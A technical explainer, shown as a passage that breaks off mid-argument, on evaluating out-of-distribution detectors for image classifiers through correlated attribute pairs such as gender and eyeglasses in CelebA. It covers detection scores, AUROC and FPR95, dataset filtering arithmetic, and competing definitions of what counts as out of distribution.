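# Testing out-of-distribution detectors with correlated image attributes

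## Image classifiers, detection scores and attributes

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags images that differ from the ones a model learned from. Suppose a classifier learns to tell men from women, and in its training photographs every man wears eyeglasses and no woman does. It then receives a photograph of a man without glasses. The training set contained men, and it contained faces without glasses, so only the combination is new. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) built this case from real photographs and measured how well several detectors picked out the new combinations.

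### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier is usually a neural network, a calculation with many adjustable numbers that turns the pixel values of an image into one number for each class, called a logit. The calculation runs through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer, called the penultimate layer, produces the feature vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that summarizes the image. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the feature vector.

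Write $h(x)$ for the feature vector of an image $x$, and $f_k(x)$ for its logit for class $k$. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Training adjusts the network so that $p_k$ is high for the correct class on the training images. With logits of 4 for "man" and 0 for "woman", softmax gives 0.982 and 0.018, and people often say that the classifier is 98% confident that the image shows a man.

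That reading is risky for unfamiliar images. The softmax values add up to one over the classes in the training set, so none of the total is left for "something else". They depend only on the gaps between logits, which the exponential magnifies, so a lead of 4 gives 98% and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%. Training also only aims to put the known classes on the right sides of a boundary. Confidence grows with distance from that boundary, even in regions with no training images, so abnormal images far from it can get high confidence, as Lee, Lee and colleagues noted in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was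 91%.

The network could confidently label the man without glasses a woman simply because it relies on glasses alone, which would be enough to classify every training photograph correctly.

### Detection scores and thresholds

A detector computes a single number from an image $x$, the detection score $s(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If higher scores mean more unusual images, the detector flags $x$ when $s(x)>\tau$ and accepts it otherwise. Many papers flip the sign, so that higher scores mean more normal images, but this makes no substantive difference. Researchers usually set $\tau$ to accept 95% of fresh in-distribution (ID) images, meaning images from the same distribution as the training data. This needs no out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which helps because nobody has a representative sample of those a system will encounter.

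In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) sort detectors by what they compute the score from. Output-based detectors use only the logits, while feature-based detectors use the internal representation, most often the penultimate feature vector.

The simplest output-based score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed and which Madras and colleagues call MaxProb. An image counts as unusual when the top class has a low probability:

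$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x)$$

Energy is also output-based. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a constant that can simply stay at 1. Energy is low when at least one logit is large, so a high energy marks an image for which no class gathered much evidence. MSP discards that information. Logits of 4 and 0 and logits of 10 and 6 give the same softmax values, 0.982 and 0.018, but their energies are about −4.02 and −10.02. With $T=1$ the relation is exact: the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For ID images the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so in MSP the two partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give a real pair, using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour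 photographs in ten classes. One of its own test images and a photograph of a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, practically a tie, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

New detectors still often start from the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on ID data, because some classes get larger logits whatever the image shows.

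Of the two feature-based scores, the Mahalanobis distance asks how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how much the features vary around those means and how they vary together. The score is

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=\min_c\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

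The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales distance by the spread of the data. If two features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score in a feature with standard deviation 1, but only 1 in a feature with standard deviation 3. The formula is based on the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class.

The name "Mahalanobis detector" covers more than one method. Lee and colleagues also change each test image slightly before scoring it and combine scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as OOD, the plain formula detected 54.5% of the OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, and the full method detected 96.4%. Zhang and Ranganath use only the penultimate layer, so Mahalanobis results from different papers may not match.

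Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption, having found that the features they examined failed a statistical test for it. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z(x)=h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance from the test image to its $k$-th closest training image:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

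Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training vector. They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10. A larger $k$ keeps one stray training image from making an odd test image look normal. Madras and colleagues use a simpler score, the distance to the single nearest ID image. They measure it in the final hidden layer, in all the network's activations joined together, and in the raw pixels. The pixel version doesn't use the classifier.

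### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers test a detector on a mix of images already known to be ID or OOD. Suppose it gives twenty ID images the scores 1 through 20 and five OOD images the scores below.

| Score of OOD image | ID images with a lower score | Flagged at a threshold of 19? |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 8 | no |
| 14.5 | 14 | no |
| 17.5 | 17 | no |
| 19.5 | 19 | yes |
| 25 | 20 | yes |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score, meaning a more unusual one, than a random ID image. For example, twenty ID and five OOD images make 100 pairs. If the five OOD images outscore 8, 14, 17, 19 and 20 of the ID images, the OOD image has the higher score in 78 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.78. A tie counts as half a pair. The curve plots the share of OOD images correctly flagged against the share of ID images wrongly flagged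 as the threshold moves, so the area under it doesn't depend on any one threshold.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. In the example, a threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, or 95%. Three of the five OOD images also fall below this threshold, so the FPR95 is 60%. A lower FPR95 is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate" because the convention treats ID as the positive class, which makes an accepted OOD image a false positive.

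A detector can look much better by AUROC than by FPR95. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, that rates an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 as "fair". The invented detector is fair by that standard and still misses three OOD images in five. The two measures can also rank two real detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, switching from MSP to energy improved the FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but lowered the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910.

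Both measures depend only on how the scores rank the images, so a score can work well as a detector even if it is useless as a probability. For example, the digit classifier assigned 91% confidence to the noise images but higher confidence to most real digits, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that OOD images tend to get more normal scores than ID images do. If the five OOD images above had scored 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 11.5, the OOD image would have scored higher in only 23 of the 100 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.23, and all five would have fallen below the threshold and been accepted as ID. A value slightly below 0.5 on a small test set may be due to chance, but a value well below it shows that the score carries information about which images are OOD, with the wrong sign. Reversing the score would raise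 the AUROC from 0.23 to 0.77, but only someone who already had labelled OOD images would know to do it, and the reversal would spoil the detector for any other OOD images that it had ranked correctly. Madras and colleagues got AUROCs below 0.5 for some of their attribute pairs.

### Latent factors, attributes and CelebA

Glasses, pose, lighting and the shape of a face are latent factors, which are properties that help to determine an image but are not pixel values. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) use a model in which a function turns a set of latent factors into pixels. A few of those factors are relevant to the class, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and others only accompany it, such as the water behind a waterbird.

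An attribute is a latent factor that the dataset labels. Latent factors without labels are of little use for building a test. With labels for gender and glasses, for example, a tester can pick out all the men without glasses, count them, and keep them out of the training set.

Madras and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. It has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each with 40 yes/no attributes. Some attributes describe specific visible features, such as Eyeglasses, Wearing Hat, Bald or Smiling. Others, such as Young and Attractive, are judgements about the whole face. Gender appears as a single attribute, Male, so "woman" in a CelebA experiment means an image labelled "no" for Male. Liu, Luo and colleagues hired a professional labelling company to annotate the images, and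 some of the labels are wrong. They also divided the data by person, with 8,000 identities for training their networks, 1,000 for fitting the final attribute classifiers and 1,000 for testing, so a classifier that follows this division is not tested on celebrities it was trained on.

### Another dataset, or another attribute

Most tests of OOD detectors don't use attributes. They take a classifier for one dataset and take the OOD images from another. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in the paper that named OOD detection. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had to flag pictures of scenes, and their digit classifier had to flag typeset characters, handwritten characters and shrunken black-and-white photographs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), existing datasets were reused because this made evaluation easier and because earlier work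 on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data.

Later papers continued this practice. For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Liu, Owens and colleagues used six OOD datasets, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. Sun and colleagues used five of the same six in their main CIFAR comparison. Ming and colleagues write that an image is commonly treated as OOD when its class is not among the training classes, such as a cow shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. They think this rule is often too simple. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues observed that most detection algorithms and benchmarks still deal only with new classes.

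A house number differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in its subject, and probably in its colours, framing and sharpness. A detector can react to any of these, and nobody can tell which from a good AUROC alone. Sun and colleagues' results depend heavily on the choice of OOD dataset. One version of their nearest-neighbour detector, which uses features from a different training method, wrongly accepted 2.4% of house numbers but 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes of small photographs.

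In a test with attributes, the image of a man without glasses comes from the same collection as the training images. The test designer can say in advance how it is meant to differ from them, which is that it breaks the training correlation between gender and eyeglasses. The designer can also choose a different pair of attributes, or weaken the correlation, and see how the detection score changes.

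## How a correlated attribute pair is built into a dataset

A test of this kind uses two attributes. The classifier learns to predict the label attribute, L, which goes together with the other attribute, the correlate C, in the training images. If both are yes/no attributes, they sort the collection into four cells, one for each combination of values, such as men without eyeglasses. The designer then decides what share of the training set and of the test set each cell supplies.

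| | C = yes | C = no |
|---|---|---|
| L = yes | common in training | rare or absent |
| L = no | rare or absent | common in training |

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, gave this construction a general form. They wanted to know when classifiers stay accurate on changed data, which is a different question from whether a detector notices the change, but both questions need the same kind of dataset. They describe an image $x$ by attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, one of which is the label, and split the distribution of images into two factors:

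$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\,p(x\mid y^{1:K})$$

The first factor is how often each combination of attributes occurs, and the second is what images with that combination look like. In this scheme, a distribution shift changes only the first. For gender and eyeglasses, the test set can contain a larger share of men without glasses than the training set did, but those men should look like any other men without glasses. A designer who renders the images can make sure of this, but one who uses photographs has to assume it.

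Wiles and colleagues use a running example of ellipses, hearts and squares coloured red, green or blue. If most of the training ellipses are blue and most of the hearts are red, shape and colour have a spurious correlation. If only a handful of training shapes are red, the dataset has low-data drift, and if none are, it has an unseen data shift. Leaving out only a combination, such as red hearts when the training set includes other red shapes and other hearts, creates a narrower gap than an unseen data shift. In the test set, they make every combination equally likely.

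A dataset can also have several shifts at once. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe coloured shapes by four attributes with three values each, which gives 81 combinations. In one of their designs, every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, and one of the three background colours is missing from the training set. Classifiers generally did worse under several shifts than under one. An unintended second shift can therefore make a test harder, and filtering a real collection such as CelebA can easily create one.

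### Choosing the pair

According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), any two attributes can form a dataset with a correlation shift. Its CelebA examples are beards with hats and smiles with neckties. A pair is only useful if the collection has enough images of all four combinations of the two attributes, and for many CelebA pairs it doesn't. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) lists the share of images with each attribute that show women, which is 99% for lipstick and rounds to 100% for heavy makeup and zero for a goatee. A test that relied on men in heavy makeup would therefore have almost no images to use. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) measured a correlation of −0.79 between the Male and lipstick labels in the unfiltered data.

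Designers also consider which pairs make a good test. Madras and colleagues picked Male and Attractive as label attributes because they are hard to predict and aren't confined to one part of the image. The attributes correlated with them, eyeglasses and hats, are small and local. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) pairs Male with Smiling because neither causes the other. These choices affect how readily the classifier relies on the correlated attribute, and they probably affect the result as much as the strength of the correlation does.

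### Perfect correlation by filtering

Madras and colleagues used the simplest method, which admits an image to the training set only if L = C. If "yes" for Male is matched to "yes" for Eyeglasses, this keeps men with glasses and women without them. The test set contains 500 held-out images with L = C and 500 with L ≠ C. The detector should flag the L ≠ C images. The researchers set aside a random fifth of the training set for validation, to decide when to stop training. The correlation is perfect in the validation set too, so good validation accuracy is not evidence that the classifier has learned about gender rather than glasses.

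Building a correlated pair depends on how many images have each of the four combinations of the two attributes. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for editing a network's internal representation of an image, lists 84,434 CelebA images with the Male label and 13,193 with the Eyeglasses label. Men make up 79.42% of the images with glasses. If that percentage covers the whole collection, these figures determine the size of all four groups to within about one image. The percentage also agrees with *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, which reports that women make up 21% of the images with glasses.

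| | Eyeglasses | No eyeglasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,478 | 73,956 | 84,434 |
| Women | 2,715 | 115,450 | 118,165 |
| Total | 13,193 | 189,406 | 202,599 |

Because only 6.5% of the images show glasses, the filter keeps 115,450 women without glasses but only 10,478 men with glasses, for a total of 125,928 images. Men fall from 42% of the collection to 8% of the training set, so a classifier that always answered "woman" would be right on 92% of the training set. The filter removes the other 76,671 images, whose attribute combinations are unseen in training. Of these, 96% are men without glasses and the rest are women with glasses.

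Madras and colleagues do not mention rebalancing the cells. If they drew each group of 500 test images at random from a pool with the proportions above, about 458 of the ID images would be women without glasses and 42 would be men with glasses. About 482 of the OOD images would be men without glasses and 18 would be women with glasses. Men would make up 8% of the training images and 52% of the test images, which would add what Wiles and colleagues call low-data drift to the spurious correlation.

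The make-up of the ID and OOD pairs behind the AUROC shows what the test would mostly measure.

| ID image | OOD image | Share of pairs, cells as they come | Share of pairs, cells balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman without glasses | Man without glasses | 88.4% | 25% |
| Man with glasses | Man without glasses | 8.0% | 25% |
| Woman without glasses | Woman with glasses | 3.2% | 25% |
| Man with glasses | Woman with glasses | 0.3% | 25% |

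In 88% of the pairs, neither face has glasses, and the detector only has to rank a man above a woman. A score that is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, ignoring glasses, would have an AUROC of 0.94 with the unbalanced cells. It would rank all of these pairs correctly, tie when both faces are of the same sex, and fail when a woman should rank above a man. With balanced cells, the same score would get exactly 0.5. A good result on the unbalanced version could therefore come from a detector that simply scores men as unusual, which would be reasonable after training on a set that is 92% women. Requiring half the test images to have L = C doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the total for each diagonal of the table but not the split within it. The uniform test set of Wiles and colleagues fixes every cell.

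Cutting the women without glasses to 10,478, the number of men with glasses, balances the training set but leaves 20,956 images, about a tenth of CelebA. Another option is to keep every image and draw each man with glasses eleven times as often as each woman without them, but this adds no new men. A balanced OOD test set of 500 images would need 250 women with glasses. The official test split has 1,289 images with glasses, of which about 265 should be women, so there are just enough.

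Reversing the pairing, so that training kept men without glasses and women with glasses, would limit a balanced training set to 5,430 images. That is about a quarter as many as the original pairing allows, even though both versions have the same attributes and the same perfect correlation.

The cells also depend on the labels. Park and He point out that the Male label records how someone classified a face from its appearance, with little documentation of how ambiguous cases were settled. Errors matter more in a small cell. If 1% of the men with glasses were labeled as women, about 105 of them would make up 4% of the "women with glasses" cell. The same error rate among men without glasses would put about 740 of them into the training set as women, so the set would contain men without glasses even though its labels showed none.

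### Partial correlation and the meaning of r

Instead of removing a cell completely, a designer can make it rare. The correlation strength, r, is the share of a class's training images that have the attribute value paired with that class. Ming and colleagues define it this way for Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land or water in the background:

$$r=P(\text{water}\mid\text{waterbird})=P(\text{land}\mid\text{landbird})$$

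Classifiers were trained with r, the share of each bird type shown on its matching background, set to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, the background carries no information about the bird. At 0.9, one waterbird in ten has a land background.

Other papers report the ordinary correlation coefficient, and the two are easy to confuse. Code each attribute as +1 or −1 and let the two classes be equally common. If r is the same in both classes, the two values of C are equally common as well, so both attributes have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation coefficient $\rho$ is then just the average of the product LC. This product is +1 when the values match, which happens with probability r, and −1 otherwise:

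$$\rho=r\cdot 1+(1-r)\cdot(-1)=2r-1$$

With balanced attributes, Ming and colleagues' r = 0.9 is a correlation of 0.8. This is the strongest setting in Funke and colleagues' CelebA training sets, which have correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 between Male and Smiling. Ming and colleagues trained a CelebA classifier to recognize grey hair, with men making up 82.9% of the grey-haired images and women 82.9% of the rest. They round this to r ≈ 0.8, but the correlation would be about 0.66 with balanced classes.

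The formula fails when one class is much larger than the other. If a share $\pi$ of the training images belongs to the first class, then a share $q=\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-r)$ has the attribute value paired with that class, and

$$\rho=(2r-1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

When r = 0.9, the correlation is 0.8 if the classes are balanced, but 0.62 if one class makes up only a tenth of the images. When r = 1, the correlation is 1 regardless of class balance.

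In the version of ColorMNIST that Ming and colleagues use, the images show the handwritten digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds. The digit 0 is paired with red and purple, and the digit 1 with green and pink. Here r is the probability of each paired colour separately, and its values are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. With four colours, 0.25 means no correlation. The share of a digit's images with either of its paired colours is 2r, or 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These shares match the three Waterbirds settings, so r = 0.45 in ColorMNIST is a stronger correlation than r = 0.7 in Waterbirds.

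*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset with a similar name, Colored MNIST, in which the digits themselves are red or green. Its labels are deliberately noisy, so the digit's correlation with the label is only 0.75, and the link between colour and label reverses between training and test. Results from the two datasets are not comparable.

Ye and colleagues also propose a measure of how far a correlation has moved between training and test, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a correlate with separate values $c$, with $p$ for training and $q$ now for test, their formula becomes

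$$d_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\sum_c\sqrt{p(c)\,q(c)}\sum_{\ell}\bigl|p(\ell\mid c)-q(\ell\mid c)\bigr|$$

where $\ell$ runs over the values of L. For balanced binary attributes and a test set with no correlation, this works out as r − 0.5. Even perfect correlation in training gives a shift of only 0.5, because half of the test images still follow the old pattern. If the test set reverses the correlation, the shift doubles to 2r − 1. Funke and colleagues tested their classifiers both ways, on uncorrelated and on anti-correlated images. For a detector the two would not be equivalent, since a fully reversed test set contains no ID images to compare with.

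Raising r from 0.9 to 1 also rules out reweighting, because the rare cells become empty. At r = 0.9, the experimenter can still compensate for the imbalance by giving images in the rare cells more weight. The standard weight, described by Wiles and colleagues, is a cell's desired share divided by its share in training. Each rare cell supplies 5% of the training images and should supply 25%, so its images get a weight of 5, while those in the common cells get 0.56. However, the training set at r = 0.9 includes some landbirds on water, so it is much less clear that a detector should flag that combination.

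### How the correlation limits the size of the dataset

With photographs, a designer mostly sets r by discarding images. Women are 58% of CelebA, so Ming and colleagues presumably reached 82.9% women among people without grey hair by leaving out many men. Funke and colleagues kept as many images as they could while matching each target correlation exactly. Their fully labelled CelebA experiment used 10,260 images, about 5% of the dataset.

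The limit is easy to calculate. In a balanced training set of $m$ images, each common cell supplies $mr/2$ and each rare cell $m(1-r)/2$. The largest possible $m$ is the one at which some cell runs out. For gender and eyeglasses, with men in glasses as a common cell, the counts above give:

| r | Correlation | Each common cell | Each rare cell | Largest balanced training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
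| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 10,860 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 35% | 15% | 18,100 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 10% | 26,195 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 45% | 5% | 23,284 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 20,956 |

These figures use the whole collection. The official training split has about four fifths of the images with glasses, and the limits shrink accordingly.

The uncorrelated set (r = 0.5) is the smallest because a quarter of its images must show women with glasses, and there are only 2,715 of these. As r rises, the required share of women with glasses falls, so the set can be larger. Above about r = 0.79, the number of men with glasses limits its size instead. Men also make up about 79% of all the images with glasses, so the largest balanced set uses every image with glasses.

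Ming and colleagues had the same problem with grey hair. They reduced r only from about 0.8 to 0.7, because the smaller groups might have made training unstable. Their CelebA results therefore have no uncorrelated baseline, unlike those for Waterbirds and ColorMNIST.

Dataset size can also distort a comparison between correlation strengths. Using every available image would mean training on more than twice as many at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.5, so a change in the detector's score could come from either the correlation or the number of images. A fair comparison would use 10,860 images at every setting, which leaves most of the data at the stronger settings unused.

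### Rendered and composited images

Rendered datasets avoid the shortage because a program can generate every combination of attributes. In dSprites, each image shows a white shape on a black background, and the program sets five latent factors. *Disentanglement in Difference* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The dataset contains every combination once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. 3D Shapes has 480,000 colour images of an object in a room, with six factors: ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen viewing angles.

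The factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes are fully crossed, so they start uncorrelated and no cell is scarce. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* ties floor colour to viewing angle in 3D Shapes. In dSprites it ties horizontal to vertical position, on the grounds that two such similar attributes are hard to tell apart. Suppose L is whether the dSprites shape is on the left or the right, and C is whether it is in the top or the bottom half. Each of the four cells has 184,320 images, so all 737,280 can be used when L and C are uncorrelated. A perfect correlation keeps half of them, 368,640, and r = 0.9 allows 409,600. A stronger correlation therefore leaves fewer images, the reverse of what happens with eyeglasses at the weaker settings.

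The designer can also add a factor to an existing dataset. dSprites has no colours, but *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) uses a version called CdSprites, which colours each shape with a probability that depends on the shape. This can produce any correlation, up to a perfect one, without discarding images. The paper calls the correlation coefficient $r_{\text{id}}$, which is different from the r of Waterbirds.

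Waterbirds applies the same idea to photographs by pasting birds onto pictures of land or water. The type of bird is the label attribute, and the background is the correlate. The designer picks the background for each bird, so a waterbird on land is as easy to make as one on water, and the number of birds doesn't limit r. This is why Ming and colleagues could lower r to 0.5 with Waterbirds but not with CelebA. However, because the images are composites, a detector could in principle react to the pasting.

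Funke and colleagues made composite images from handwritten digits. For each image, they drew a pair of digits, such as 3 and 8, from a table with the correlation they wanted. They then picked a random example of each digit, covered parts of both and put them side by side. Making new images throughout training gave them more data than a fixed set would have. Using digits for both L and C also made the two attributes equally easy to see, unlike gender and eyeglasses. The digits are white on black, so they used grey patches to cover them, because a black patch in the wrong place can turn an 8 into a 3.

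## What counts as out of distribution when attributes are correlated

Take again the gender classifier whose training photographs showed only men with eyeglasses and women without them. Someone who calls a new image OOD for this classifier could mean any of four things:

- The image has an unseen combination of familiar attribute values. The training set included women and it included glasses, but never a woman with glasses.
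- The image has a new value of an attribute. A woman in swimming goggles is an example, because the training faces had either glasses or nothing over their eyes.
- The image belongs to a new class. A dog is neither a man nor a woman, so neither of the classifier's answers can be correct.
- The classifier gets the image wrong.

The last of these depends on the classifier as well as the image. The table compares two imaginary classifiers that both label every training photograph correctly, one using only glasses and the other using only gender.

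| Image | Unseen combination | New kind of eyewear | New class | Error if the classifier uses glasses | Error if the classifier uses gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with glasses | no | no | no | no | no |
| Woman with glasses | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Woman in goggles | no | yes | no | perhaps | no |
| Dog | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Woman without glasses, with a shadow that looks like frames | no | no | no | yes | no |

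Whether something counts as a new value or a new class depends on the task. If the task were to classify eyewear, goggles would be a new class, and none of the classifier's labels would be correct for the same photograph.

Many papers use only two categories, covariate shift and semantic shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) defines them in the usual way: a covariate shift changes the images but leaves their labels valid, and a semantic shift introduces classes that were not in the classifier's training data. By this rule, the woman with glasses and the woman in goggles are both covariate shifts. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) also counts new attributes of known classes as semantic shifts, which would make the woman in goggles a semantic shift.

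Asking whether an image comes from the training distribution doesn't help much. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that this distribution has no clear boundary, so anyone who builds an OOD test set has to make subjective choices. Their example is photographs brightened by increasing amounts, with no obvious point at which they become OOD. A test based on attributes has a clearer boundary, at least when the correlation is perfect, because the designer can use the labels to decide which images are OOD. At r = 0.9, however, women with glasses are rare ID images. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish outliers, which may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, from images that come from a different distribution.

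Li and colleagues argue that an output-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and that a feature-based score measures whether the image's features are far from those of the training images. Neither kind of score directly measures any of the four targets. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether its features could be used to detect dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats. A classifier that relies on glasses could likewise produce the same features for a woman with glasses as for a man with glasses.

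### Errors of a particular classifier

For Guérin and colleagues, the real purpose of a detector is to catch the classifier's errors. They write $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer to an image $x$ and define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of images it gets right:

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal detector accepts the images in this set and rejects all others. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection and regard OOD detection as a stand-in for it.

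Whether an image is out of distribution can be a poor guide to whether a classifier will get it wrong. A CIFAR-10 classifier got 93.7% of the original test images right, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. A perfect OOD detector would accept every original and reject every brightened copy. With 1,000 images of each kind, it would reject 804 images that the classifier got right along with 196 that it got wrong, and it would accept the 63 originals that the classifier got wrong.

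Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose the same rule for all kinds of shift. A detector should accept an image $x$ with true label $y$ when the classifier $f$ gets it right, $f(x)=y$, and reject it when $f(x)\neq y$. It should therefore reject every image of a new class, because the classifier cannot get those right, as well as ID images that the classifier gets wrong, and accept covariate-shifted images that the classifier gets right. Earlier rules become special cases. Rejecting every covariate-shifted image would be correct if the classifier were always right on ID images and always wrong on shifted ones, and accepting them all would be correct if it were always right on both.

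Real classifiers fall in between. Averly and Chao tested two classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of those classes in other styles. A standard network classified 36.2% of the shifted images correctly. A network from CLIP, a model with much more varied training data, classified 60.6% correctly, so rejecting all of them would discard mostly correct answers. A detector based on maximum softmax probability, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, accepted 71.6% of the shifted images for the standard network and 92.3% for the CLIP network. A benchmark that treats every shifted image as OOD would therefore give the CLIP network a worse detection result, even though it classifies those images more accurately.

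Under this definition, a detector should reject the woman with glasses if the classifier relies on glasses and accept her if it relies on gender. A benchmark would need a new answer key for each classifier, which is inconvenient but possible, since the test images have labels. A more serious drawback is that the definition treats lucky guesses the same as well-founded correct answers. If a classifier could only guess on women in goggles, it would be right about half the time, and the detector would be supposed to accept those correct guesses. Someone deciding whether to trust the classifier might want a warning about all the guesses.

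### One photograph in two benchmarks

People can agree that the woman with glasses is an unseen combination and still disagree about whether a detector should flag her image. In the test by Madras and colleagues, the detector should flag it because L ≠ C. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) build benchmarks in *Red PANDA* in which a detector should not flag images like this one.

Their example is a system that looks for traffic violations in video. In the normal footage used for training, all the taxi drivers are women and all the bus drivers are men. Existing methods would probably flag a woman driving a bus lawfully, because the combination is new. The operator wants to find bad driving, so this would be a false alarm, and it would affect women in particular.

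Cohen and colleagues let the operator name a nuisance attribute, which should never affect whether an image counts as anomalous. If $n$ is the nuisance attribute and $a, b, c, \dots$ are the relevant ones, the correct answer is a function $f_a(a,b,c,\dots)$ that does not depend on $n$. A familiar image shares all its attributes, including $n$, with some normal training image. A true anomaly differs from the normal training images in a relevant attribute. A pseudo-anomaly has familiar relevant attributes but combines them with $n$ in a new way, and the detector should treat it as normal. In one of their datasets, of shoe photographs and sketches, the true anomalies are slippers. The pseudo-anomalies are photographs of sandals and sketches of boots, because the training set shows sandals only in sketches and boots only in photographs.

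The woman with glasses fits the definition of a pseudo-anomaly whether the operator names glasses or gender as the nuisance attribute. In either case, her value for the other attribute already appears in the training set, which includes both women and people with glasses.

Both benchmarks can use the same measurement, an AUROC that compares unseen combinations with familiar images. Madras and colleagues want it to be near 1, while Cohen and colleagues want it to be near 0.5, which would mean that the detector treats the two groups alike. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would therefore do very well on the first benchmark and badly on the second, even if both used the same photographs.

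Which benchmark is right depends on what the user wants the detector for. Two users could have the same training images and the same photograph of her, yet need different benchmarks. A shop that counts male and female visitors would want a warning, because a wrong answer would distort the count. An archivist searching a collection of portraits for files that don't show a face would not want her photograph flagged.

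Safety engineers can write down part of this purpose as an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which people intend a system to work. Dario and colleagues, who study systems that find the runway in images taken during landing, separate images outside this domain from images that are inside it but outside the training distribution. If the shop's system is meant for all adult visitors, the dog is outside its domain. The woman with glasses is inside it, and the problem is that the training data didn't cover her. The scheme relies on someone being able to specify the domain, but Dario and colleagues note that engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't specify it fully.

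### The argument for flagging an unseen combination

The case for flagging the woman with glasses doesn't depend on knowing that the classifier gets her wrong. It runs as follows:

1. In the training images, L and C always match.
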